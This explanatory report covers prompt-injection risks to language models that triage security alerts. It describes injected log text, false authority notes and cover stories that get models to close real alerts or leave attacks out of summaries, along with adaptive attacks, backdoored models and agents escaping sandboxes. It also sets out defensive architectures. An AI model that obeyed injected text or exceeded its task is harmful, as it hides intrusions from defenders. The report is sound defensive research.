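# Security by construction for language models that supervise cyber defence: architectures, assumptions and known limits

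## What a supervisory model does, and what security by construction means

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organisation's network and respond to attacks. It works mainly from logs, which are records of activity on web servers, mail servers, laptops and firewalls. A web server, for instance, logs a line for every page a visitor requests. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects these logs, makes them searchable and runs detection rules over them. When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert, and someone has to decide whether the alert reflects an attack.

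A security alert usually does not indicate a real attack. Engineers write detection rules broadly to avoid missing attacks, so ordinary activity triggers them all day. Analysts at a large organisation may face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a tiny fraction are real compromises. In tier-1 triage, the first look at an alert, an analyst either closes it or escalates it to more senior colleagues for deeper investigation. Analysts may never look at a closed alert again, so closing one wrongly lets an attack continue. Needless escalations take up the time of senior colleagues, who have little to spare.

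A SOC also has response tools, which change systems instead of recording what happens on them. A firewall can drop all traffic from a given address. A small program on each machine can cut that machine off from the network while investigators keep a private channel to it. These tools take effect within seconds, even when the decision to use them is wrong.

### Where the language model comes in

A large language model becomes an agent when the software around it lets it call tools, such as a log search. In a security operations centre (SOC), the agent can triage alerts, investigate them by running searches and reading the results, and order responses. A supervisory model, or supervisor, is a language model that reads alerts and reports in a defensive system and decides which agents or tools act, and how.

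A supervisor might receive an alert that one outside address has sent a burst of malformed requests to a public web server. It searches the server's logs for other activity from that address and looks the address up in threat intelligence, the published lists of addresses, files and techniques that defenders have tied to attackers. Then it may close the alert, open a ticket for an analyst, block the address at the firewall, or isolate the server from the network. An unnecessary ticket wastes some of an analyst's attention. An unnecessary block can shut out a customer, or all customers at once if the address belongs to the company's payment provider. Isolating the server takes the website down, which is what some attackers want.

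When nobody is trying to deceive the model, a carefully organised system can sort such alerts well. The evidence comes from *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity through a working SIEM and gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks. The model saw only the alert and had to decide what to search for. It did badly under five common ways of organising its reasoning, the best of which dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, or 40.4%. The agents tended to treat an empty search result as evidence that the alert was harmless. One method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, against 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Having the model check its own answer made the results worse, and one self-checking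 method changed 132 correct decisions to wrong ones while correcting 25.

Their own system, AIDA, splits the work into four roles. A Strategist requests evidence and commits to a proposed verdict. An Executor, an ordinary program with no language model, runs the searches. An Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A Judge then decides, and may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was sufficiently complete. On the same alerts, AIDA missed 7 of 225 attacks (3.1%). Its F1 score was 0.958, against 0.744 for the best other method. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of escalated alerts that were real attacks) and recall (the share of real attacks that the system escalated). AIDA passed 18.4% of alerts to analysts. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took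 about 13 seconds to process.

These results are good, but the task is narrow. Two kinds of noisy web scanning account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA missed all three alerts about service scanning and one of the two about an intruder gaining higher privileges. It is also unclear whether the debate between the roles accounts for most of the performance. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone scored 0.917 and the full system 0.952, but the sample is too small to confirm the difference. The score on a second recording from the same family of data was 0.927.

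AIDA chooses only between closing and escalating an alert, and the reported experiments include no attack on the model itself. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that manipulated evidence could mislead the system, and they recommend human review for high-impact decisions. Their rule for closing an alert requires positive evidence of a harmless cause, but in the web-server example the suspect writes part of that evidence.

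### Prompt injection

A web server's log records text that visitors send, including the page they requested and the name of their browser. An attacker can replace the browser name with a sentence, such as a note saying that the security team has authorised this scan and that analysts should close any related alerts. If the supervisory model reads the note and follows it, the model will close the alert about the attack.

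This is indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads while working, such as a log line or web page. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the conversation. Direct injection against a SOC requires access to an analyst's console, or an analyst who pastes in the attacker's instructions, while indirect injection can require only a request to a public server.

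Databases once had the same problem. Programs query them in a language called SQL, and a careless program builds its query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed: `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '`, then the typed name, then a closing quotation mark. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` ends the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's orders. Parameterised queries fixed this. The program sends the query with an empty slot, and the database works out the query's structure before the visitor's text goes into the slot, so the database can treat that text only as a value. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, draw the lesson that setting the query's structure in advance worked where detecting suspicious input had failed.

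A language model has no separate slot for data. It receives the operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the log lines as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and it computes its output from the whole sequence. SQL's grammar lets a parser tell a command from a value, but English grammar has no way to mark a sentence as data, and developers train models to follow instructions. Developers can put labels around the untrusted part, but the labels are just more text in the sequence. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models do not separate instructions from data well enough for practical use, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably makes them do so.

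### Training and filtering

Many defences leave the structure of the system alone and try to make the model, or something that inspects its input, better at resisting. Developers reword the prompt, train the model on examples of injection, or add a filter, often another model, that looks for hidden instructions. On paper the results were excellent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of them at rates above 90%. (The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached.)

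Nasr and colleagues got different results from earlier evaluations because they used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence and revises until they work. Earlier evaluations had mostly replayed fixed lists of known attacks, or run generic attack programs without adjusting them to the defence. The revisions came from automated search, reinforcement learning and more than 500 participants in an online contest.

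One of the twelve, Spotlighting, marks the untrusted text, for instance with special delimiters, so that the model can avoid following instructions inside it. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. Against these defences, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted injections, had success rates as low as 1%. Attacks found by automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One injection that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's steps as a compulsory credential check to complete before the user's task. Repeating the request helped little because obeying the attacker looked like progress on it. Filters and training did no better in these tests. Narisetty and colleagues report from the same work attack success rates above 90% against the filters PromptGuard and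 Model Armor, and 96% against MetaSecAlign, a training method.

The result shows that a low success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts. However, some of the twelve defences addressed jailbreaks, in which the user himself coaxes a model into harmful answers. The attackers also had large computing budgets, and the success rates are not comparable between defences.

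Training has also advanced since 2025, and the strongest example now includes an adaptive attacker in the training loop. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside the models that must resist it. GPT-Red earns reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn it for resisting while still finishing their tasks. By OpenAI's own figures, the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, with no measured loss of ability and no rise in needless refusals. This is a real advance, though it was measured against the opponent that the model trained with. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, reported results for a separate set of indirect injections from Gray Swan, a firm that runs public contests in attacking AI systems.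 It reported that a single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, and that an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. The two tests differ in kind, so the gap does not measure any one thing, but a designer who relied on the 0.05% figure would have badly underestimated the failure rate on the second test.

### What repetition does to a small failure rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

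For example, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on this late-2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with one hundred. The attacker would have done much better if each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success. (Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker for coding tasks. This seems to be a mistake, since Anthropic published different Shade results for this model, at 1 and 200 attempts.)

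| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | If all attempts were independent | If 63% of targets yield at 7.5% per attempt and the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The reported curve lies below the curve for independent attempts because some targets are weaker than others. Attacks on the weak targets succeed early, which leaves the stronger ones for later attempts. The last column is only an illustration, but it shows that the three figures are consistent with attacks never succeeding against over a third of the targets. The figures are about as consistent with attacks on those targets succeeding once in many thousands of attempts, and a hundred attempts cannot distinguish the two. The independence formula is therefore a pessimistic bound when targets vary, but a defender who doesn't know which kind of target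 he runs may have little else to plan with. At OpenAI's 0.05%, a thousand independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 39%, and an attacker can send a thousand requests to a public web server for almost no money.

The Opus 4.5 figures are now out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 was released in September 2026, and the test report that accompanies it, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), gives attack success rates of 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% at 1, 10 and 15 attempts on Gray Swan's newer benchmark of indirect injections. The benchmark consists of fixed attacks that people had developed against other models. The report also covers an adaptive attacker, a strengthened version of Shade, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 38 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and all 40 against Claude Opus 5. Against Opus 5, 90.9% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the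 previous version of Shade on the same scenarios. Anthropic fairly calls this test highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the scenarios it then attacked. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed.

Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives the requests that Anthropic's classifier flags for dangerous cybersecurity content. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a success. This should worry a SOC in particular, because a supervisor reads about attacks all day. It seems likely to trigger such a classifier often and so have much of its work done by the weaker model, though Anthropic tested coding rather than alert handling.

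Filters reduce the share of attempts that succeed more than they reduce the chance that an attacker eventually succeeds. Anthropic's probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, cut the strengthened attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% of attempts to 12.8%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. In a browser test, probes combined with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls stopped every attack across 110 scenarios, but the testers had written their injections against an older model and did not revise them against the safeguards.

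The choice of model still matters a good deal. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in Gray Swan's public tracker, success rates within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Models with open weights, which an organisation can download and run on its own machines, generally did worse, but some SOCs will want one so that their logs stay on site. In the AIDA study, a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, matched GPT-4.1 at triage, but the test included no attackers, so its scores don't measure resistance to injection.

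### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Security by construction means designing a system that, under stated assumptions, limits what can happen whatever the model outputs. The designer assumes that an injection will sometimes succeed. Suppose that the blocking tool in the web-server example accepts only the address named in the original alert and refuses any address on a list of business partners. An injected instruction to block the payment provider then fails however well the attacker words it and however often he tries, so *p* is zero for that outcome.

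The zero holds only if the tool's check has no bug, the attacker cannot edit the list of partners or forge the address in the alert, and the supervisor has no other route to the firewall. The trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. The language model should stay outside it, because nobody can currently vouch for how a model will respond to hostile text. The smaller the trusted base, the more likely it is that someone can check it.

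The check is a reference monitor, a mechanism outside the model that checks actions against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues credit this decades-old idea to Anderson and use his three requirements as a checklist: the system must invoke the monitor on every access, attackers must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. A second language model that approves or rejects the supervisor's actions is not small enough to verify, and it is open to injection too.

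Least privilege, one of the design principles Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975, means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. If a supervisor's only job is to open tickets, it should hold no firewall credentials. It then cannot misuse them, and nobody has to write a policy about when it may use them.

The design protects integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is protection against improper change, which for an agent mostly means protection against actions that an attacker chose. Blocking the wrong address is an integrity failure. Confidentiality is protection against information reaching people who should not have it. If a supervisor copies a password from a log line into a query to an outside threat-intelligence service, that is a confidentiality failure, even if its verdict on the alert is right. Narisetty and colleagues judge that most published designs control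 actions well but do a poor job of preventing leaks. They also caution that researchers have tested these designs mainly against fixed attacks, the same practice that made the twelve broken defences look stronger than they were.

Stricter defences reduce utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes with the defence in place. Under a classical rule from Biba's integrity model, a component that reads untrusted data drops to that data's trust level and may no longer authorise actions above it. Applied literally, the rule would bar the supervisor from blocking anything once it had read a single log line, and reading log lines is most of its job. Much of the design work is finding exceptions that an attacker cannot exploit.

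Closing the alert is harder to protect than blocking or isolating. A tool can refuse to act on an address on a list, but a correct closure and one that an attacker tricked the supervisor into making are the same permitted call with the same arguments, so a monitor that checks only the call can't distinguish them. The designer can stop the supervisor from closing alerts, which sends more alerts to analysts, or can require a reason for closure based on records no visitor can write to, such as the security team's calendar of authorised scans.

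## Listing who can attack the supervisor and through which inputs

The check that protects the payment provider works only if the attacker cannot edit the list of partners or forge the address in the alert. A threat model records these assumptions. It lists the attackers, the inputs each can write to, what they want, and what the designer believes they cannot do. The design's guarantees cover only the attackers listed in the threat model, so a reviewer should read it first.

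Two published threat models for language models in a SOC assume quite different attackers. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) assumes an attacker on the internet who can send traffic to public servers but has no credentials or access to the internal network, and cannot change a log entry once the SIEM has stored it. This attacker knows that a language model reads the logs, but not how its prompt is worded. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can get any text they need into a log and can also tamper with outside threat intelligence, but cannot access the SIEM's own systems or the model's access keys.

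The supervisor in the web-server example faces both of these attackers. Its designer should also list an intruder who already controls a machine inside the network and a supplier whose tool or feed the supervisor uses. It is unclear how often anyone attacks SOC models this way. A practitioner at the security firm Sophos writes in SC Media that the best-known cases of indirect injection are still research demonstrations. He also cites a Google study that reported a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

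### The inputs

A trust label records who could have written a piece of text. Text is trusted here if only people or programs the organisation has authorised could have written it, and untrusted otherwise. A model's output takes the lowest label of anything the model had read, because any of it might have influenced the output.

| Input | Who can write to it | Trust label |
|---|---|---|
| Log fields copied from the visitor's request | Anyone who can reach the server | Untrusted |
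| Log fields the server fills in itself, such as the time | The server, or an intruder who controls it | Trusted while the server is sound |
| Threat-intelligence feeds | The provider, its contributors, and anyone who breaks into the connection | Untrusted |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | Trusted after review, for the reviewed version only |
| Stored memory | The supervisor, after reading whatever was in its context | Lowest label in that context |
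| Reports from other agents | The reporting agent | Lowest label among the things that agent read |
| The analyst's request | The analyst, and the author of anything the analyst pastes in | Trusted, except for pasted text |

A web visitor chooses the page address he requests, the browser name, the body of the request and any username he tries to log in with. Pandey and Bhujang add the names in DNS queries, the lookups that turn a domain name into an address. They point out that delivering an instruction takes the attacker no extra effort. Servers routinely log attacks, and the same request can carry both the attack and the instruction to ignore it. An attacker who instead plants an instruction on a web page has to hope that an agent visits it.

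Attackers may also be able to insert a lot of text. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI assistant that connects to email, cloud platforms and local machines. OpenClaw copied parts of incoming web requests into its logs, so a visitor could insert nearly 15 KB of text, or several pages. Other systems shorten or drop fields before they reach the SIEM. Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, therefore tests which attacker-controlled fields pass through a real enterprise pipeline and reach the agents. A designer can run a similar test by sending harmless marked strings to their own servers and checking which ones appear in the supervisor's context.

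A supervisor should not trust logs just because they are internal. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a simulated company network in which intruders and dishonest employees can write to code change titles, program command lines, executable file paths and the reasons given in emergency access requests. An intruder with full control of a server can also rewrite its log entries before they leave the machine.

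Gazani and colleagues label whole systems instead of fields. They call logs and feeds untrusted, the SIEM semi-trusted, and the language model "trusted but vulnerable". This is too coarse for the web-server example, where an alert contains both the name of the detection rule, which comes from the SIEM, and the requested page, which comes from the attacker. Any single label for the alert will be wrong for one of those fields. Calling the model trusted is also misleading if the design is supposed to work when somebody has deceived the model.

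The attacker has some control over the connecting address, even though the server records it. He cannot easily forge it for an ordinary web request, but he can choose which machine to attack from. If he attacks through a gateway that thousands of customers share, the address in the alert is correct, but blocking it also blocks those customers.

Threat-intelligence feeds often take submissions from the public. Gazani and colleagues describe an attacker who reports an address as malicious and hides an injection in the accompanying description. The attacker could also intercept a poorly secured connection to the feed's provider, or break into the provider itself. The injection then stays in the feed until an ordinary event makes the SIEM look up that address, perhaps months later. A feed can also do damage without any hidden instruction. If someone lists the payment provider's address as an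 attacker's, a supervisor that reasons correctly from the feed will try to block it. A filter that looks for instructions will miss a false fact, so the untrusted label has to cover facts as well as instructions.

A tool description is the text that tells the model what a tool does and how to call it. Outsiders usually can't change it, but the tool's supplier can, and the model reads it in every session before it sees an alert. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and that no vendor can protect them from the combination. The organisation should review each description and pin its version so that an update can't change the text unnoticed. The tool's output needs its own label, because even a reviewed log-search tool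 returns lines that attackers wrote.

Some agents keep notes between sessions. If the supervisor reads a log line claiming that an address belongs to an authorised scanner and stores this as a fact, every later session starts with the attacker's claim in the context and no indication of its source. The Sophos practitioner compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads every session, and advises security teams to log every write to memory as a security event. Reports from other agents carry the same risk, since an agent that summarises a hostile log can pass on the attacker's text.

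Only the analyst's request should carry instructions, but it often includes other people's text, such as a suspicious email pasted below a question. An interface can keep the analyst's instructions distinct from pasted text by putting that text in a separate field.

The inventory should also include the reference records that the supervisor uses to decide what is normal, such as staff roles, on-call schedules and lists of known devices. In Canale's simulation, the share of attacks that still reached analysts fell from 30% to 21% when the triage model did not have these records. They should be labelled trusted only if few people can edit them, since one false entry can make an attack look legitimate.

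### Harmful actions, leaks and suppression

An attacker who can influence the supervisor may want it to take a harmful action, such as blocking the payment provider or isolating the web server. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how readily models can be steered this way in a related setting, where agents read cloud logs to find faults and then run commands to repair them. Shah put 32 injected texts in the logs and tried each five times against eight models. In the active repair condition, agents ran the attacker's command word for word in between 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). Telling the agents not to execute fixes brought most models to 0%, but Llama still ran the command in 30.0% of trials, so an instruction in the prompt did not reliably prevent execution.

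An attacker may also want the supervisor to leak data, for example by copying a password into an outside lookup. Internal logs also contain customer names and details of the organisation's defences. Willison notes that such data can leave through any tool that can make a web request, through loading an image, or through a link shown to the analyst to click.

The third goal is suppression, in which the attacker gets the supervisor to close a real alert or leave an attack out of its report. This matters more in defence than in most other uses of agents. Someone who hijacks an email assistant usually wants it to send something, but someone already attacking a web server gains if the defenders do nothing. Suppression works even if the supervisor has no dangerous tools, because a misleading summary is enough. It is also unlikely to be discovered, because a wrongly closed alert looks like the thousands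 of correctly closed ones around it, whereas customers complain within the hour if the supervisor blocks the wrong address.

Suppression also has less obvious forms. Seymour includes decoy investigations, which send the agent after something harmless, and denial of analysis, in which it reaches no conclusion. Gazani and colleagues describe how an attacker can deny analysis by filling the log with so much text that the model runs out of context.

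An attack may trigger several alerts, so closing one does not always hide the attack. Canale therefore distinguishes alerts that the model wrongly closes from attacks left with no open alert, and only those attacks disappear from the analysts' queue. For each attack in the threat model, it is useful to identify the alerts that contain no text the attacker could have written.

### How well injected log text suppresses alerts

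Pandey and Bhujang tested suppression directly, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated 200 log entries for each condition, 120 malicious and 80 harmless, from templates for attacks such as SQL injection, login attempts with stolen passwords, and data hidden in DNS traffic. They added one injected text to each malicious entry, in a randomly chosen field that an outsider could write to.

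The injected texts fell into four classes. Plain overrides are commands to disregard the model's instructions. False authority claims look like notes from security staff. Imitations of log structure copy the markers that end a block of log data, then add a forged verdict that seems to come from the surrounding software. The last class disguises an instruction as encoded data.

Pandey and Bhujang tested each class against four set-ups. The first was a bare prompt. The second put every field inside tags and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. The third added a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the tags and warning but restricted the output to fixed labels or prewritten sentences. Testing each combination on three tasks gave 48 conditions. In classification, an attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign. In summarisation, it succeeded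 if the summary accepted the injected claim, omitted the attack or concluded, contrary to the log, that the activity was harmless. In remediation (advising on a response), it succeeded if the model recommended doing nothing or discouraged escalation.

| Task and class of attack | Bare prompt | Tags and warning | Tags, warning and filter | Tags, warning and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
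| Classification, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Remediation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Remediation, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Plain overrides never succeeded in classification under any set-up, and succeeded at most 15% of the time in the other tasks. Instructions disguised as encoded data failed in every task and set-up. The main rates have a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring columns mean little.

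Summaries did worst, probably because the model has to choose which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt, and it can get any of these wrong. Under the bare prompt, imitated structure succeeded on 96% of summaries, yet none of them carried an explicit "benign" label. The model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. In one case it described an unmistakable SQL injection as routine application traffic. A monitor that searched the output for false "benign" labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

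Against false authority claims in classification, fixed outputs did worse than tags and a warning alone (33% against 15%). Pandey and Bhujang suggest, but did not test, that the model has already treated the false claim as true by the time the restriction applies, and that having fewer possible answers pushes more doubtful cases towards "benign". A fixed set of answers does not protect a decision if the attacker's preferred answer is in the set.

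Averaged over all attack classes and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% with the bare prompt to 11.8% with fixed outputs. Both averages understate the risk, because half of each comes from two classes that hardly ever worked and that a real attacker would not use. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the averages are 50.5% and 23.5%.

The experiment has no condition without injected text, which would normally make it hard to tell suppression from plain error. The disguised instructions mostly make up for this, because they added text to the same kinds of entries and never suppressed anything. The model could evidently recognise these attacks when the added text did not mislead it. More serious limitations are that the logs were synthetic, the model is old and had no tools, and the attackers never revised their texts. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from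 earlier research on injection. It predicted that plain overrides would succeed 92% of the time in classification under the bare prompt, but they succeeded 0% of the time against the real model, so a designer who took a list of attacks from that research would have prepared for the wrong one.

### Newer models and attackers who adapt

Canale ran a comparable test on two newer Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, and found that fixed injections hardly worked. The prompt told the models to treat every field as untrusted data. Each simulated case ran twice, with and without the injected text, so that changes in the verdict could be attributed to the text. When the simulator put injections in half of the fields that the attacker could write to, they appeared in 13 attack cases for flash-lite and 7 for Gemini 4, and neither model closed a case because of them. When the simulator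 filled all of those fields, the injections led flash-lite to close one additional case, but it left open three others that it had closed without them. They led Gemini 4 to close none, and it tended to treat the injected text as a further sign of an attack.

Canale is right to call this a weak test. In the older study, false authority worked 15% of the time in classification against tags and a warning. At that rate, 13 cases would show no successes about one time in eight. The injected texts in this test were also mostly instructions to the model, and plain instructions had failed in the older study too. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to from their headline figures.

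The results changed when the attacker could adapt. Canale had a language model write text for the fields the attacker controlled, see only the verdict, and try again. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attack cases without injection. The attacker got 22% of the other 27 closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 without injection. The attacker got 17% of the other 24 closed on the first attempt and no more within four attempts.

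The successful texts were cover stories that made the activity look like approved maintenance or a routine check, without giving the model any instructions. Warning the model to treat every field as data does not help here, because a cover story is false data. AIDA's rule for closing alerts is exposed to the same trick.

Canale's attacker could see the model's verdicts, which is unrealistic because an outsider rarely can. An outsider may be able to guess the verdict from whether anyone blocks him. More than 80% of the attempts led the model to call the case malicious, so a SOC that counts such verdicts per source might notice the attacker before he succeeds.

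Mistakes without any injection did at least as much damage. In a separate run, flash-lite and Gemini 4 each triaged the alerts for 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. Both removed about 90% of the false alarms, but flash-lite left 17 of the attacks with no open alert and Gemini 4 left 12. This is far worse than AIDA's 3.1%, though the data and alerts were quite different, and both studies used simulated or replayed activity. A test of suppression should include the same cases without injected text, so that the model's own errors are not attributed to the attacker.

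### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Once the inputs and goals are listed, a short rule can show which combinations are dangerous. Willison's rule, the lethal trifecta, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Through the untrusted content, an attacker can instruct such an agent to fetch a secret and send it to him. Willison gives the example of a tool for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that provided all three because it could read issues filed by strangers, access private code and publish changes.

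The trifecta covers only theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

A new session starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not run autonomously, and a human or another reliable check must validate its actions.

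The web-server supervisor has all three. It reads text from attackers, it sees internal logs and can reach a production server, and it blocks addresses and queries outside services. Removing any one of these makes the supervisor less useful. Without untrustworthy inputs, it would see the rule name and the time but not the requested page, which is often needed to tell a real attack from noise. Without sensitive systems, it would have nothing to defend. The practical choice is usually to remove or supervise the third, so that the supervisor investigates and recommends while people approve the blocks, although this returns some of the work to the analysts. The Sophos practitioner similarly says that the agents people want tend to need all three.

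Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, praised Meta's rule but objected that two properties can already be too many, because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes every system that matters for security, so an agent without that property can change only things of no consequence, for instance inside a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label for two-property designs in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection but makes the rule stricter than it looks. Under it, a supervisor that has one working firewall credential but no access to private logs still has all three properties.

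Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a broader version of the criticism. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, said that both rules help limit damage but are not complete defences, and that research had shown attacks working with only two properties present.

Suppression is an example of such an attack. Meta states that its Rule of Two does not cover lower-consequence outcomes of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. That ranking is reasonable for an email assistant, but in a SOC the attacker may want a report that leaves out the intrusion. A supervisor that only reads logs and writes summaries satisfies the rule, yet GPT-4o-mini omitted or played down attacks even though it had no tools. The rule is a good first check for harmful actions and leaks, but the designer has to deal with suppression separately.

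### What threat models usually leave out

Most threat models, including the two at the start of this section, assume that the language model itself has not been tampered with. But someone might have altered its training or weights so that it misbehaves when a certain phrase appears. An organisation that downloads an open model to keep its logs on site should ask who could have altered the file. Trust labels on the inputs give little protection against such a model, because the trigger can be an innocent-looking word. Limits outside the model still apply, but the designer must assume the worst output on every alert, not only on those that contain hostile text.

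Threat models also tend to assume a careful user. Meta gives the example of someone who confirms a warning without reading it. An analyst who approves forty blocks in a row may also stop reading them, and the design's protection is then limited by how carefully the analyst checks each one.

A model may also exceed its task when nobody is attacking it. The Sophos practitioner writing in SC Media mentions agents that escaped their sandboxes because they could not finish their work inside. Trust labels would not catch a supervisor that exceeded its task using a valid firewall credential. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not by itself establish what an agent is permitted to do.

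## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

If a supervisor reads a hostile log line and then chooses its next tool call, whoever wrote that line can influence the choice. Several designs prevent this by fixing the plan before any model reads untrusted text. The planner, which may be a model or another component, decides which steps and tool calls the task needs. Other parts of the system may read the logs afterwards, but they cannot add a step to the plan.

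Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns for limiting what untrusted text can do to an agent in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their starting rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to follow this rule reliably while both agents and their defences depend on current language models. Each pattern therefore restricts the tasks an agent can do in order to protect it.

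"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" matches its patterns to ten applications, including an email assistant, a medical chatbot and a software engineering agent. None of them monitors a network. The closest is a résumé screener, which has a milder form of the supervisor's problem because it reads text written by the people it judges.

### The six patterns

The action-selector pattern is the strictest. The model reads a request and picks from a fixed list of actions, sometimes filling in the blanks of a template such as a prepared database query. It never sees what the actions return, so hostile text in the results cannot influence it. An analyst could type "cut web-03 off the network", and the model would pick the isolation tool. Whoever writes the request can still steer the model towards any action on the list. If the SOC feeds whole alerts to the selector,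 a web visitor whose text appears in an alert can steer it too, so the list should not include closing the alert.

Plan-then-execute lets the model see tool results, but only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to a manager, the agent plans one call to read the calendar and another to email the manager. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a call or change the recipient, but it can replace the whole body of the email.

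In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each untrusted document and returns a small answer, and a later step combines the answers. The models that read the documents have no tools that could do harm. The later step can be an ordinary program. It can also be a model with tools, if a program first checks that each answer has a safe form, such as a number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A hostile file can cause the model reading it to misclassify it as an invoice, but it cannot affect how any other file is classified.

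A SOC could use map-reduce by having a separate model instance classify each log entry and a program count the suspicious ones. If one entry contains a claim that the whole scan was authorised, only the instance classifying that entry receives it. This protection is weaker for logs than for invoices, because the attacker writes most of the entries that matter and can put the claim in all of them. Classifying entries separately also misses patterns across entries, such as five hundred failed logins in a minute, unless the program checks for them.

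Context minimisation deletes text from the model's context once it is no longer needed. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the system deletes the request, and the model writes its reply from the query results. The injection can then affect the reply only through the query. The same step would help when an analyst pastes a suspicious email below a question. The supervisor would turn the question into searches, and the system would delete the email before the supervisor writes its report.

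The other two patterns divide the work between models. In the dual-LLM pattern, one model plans and another reads untrusted text. In code-then-execute, which extends this pattern, the planner writes a complete program that can call tools and send untrusted text to models without tools. An injection in that text can still change what those models return.

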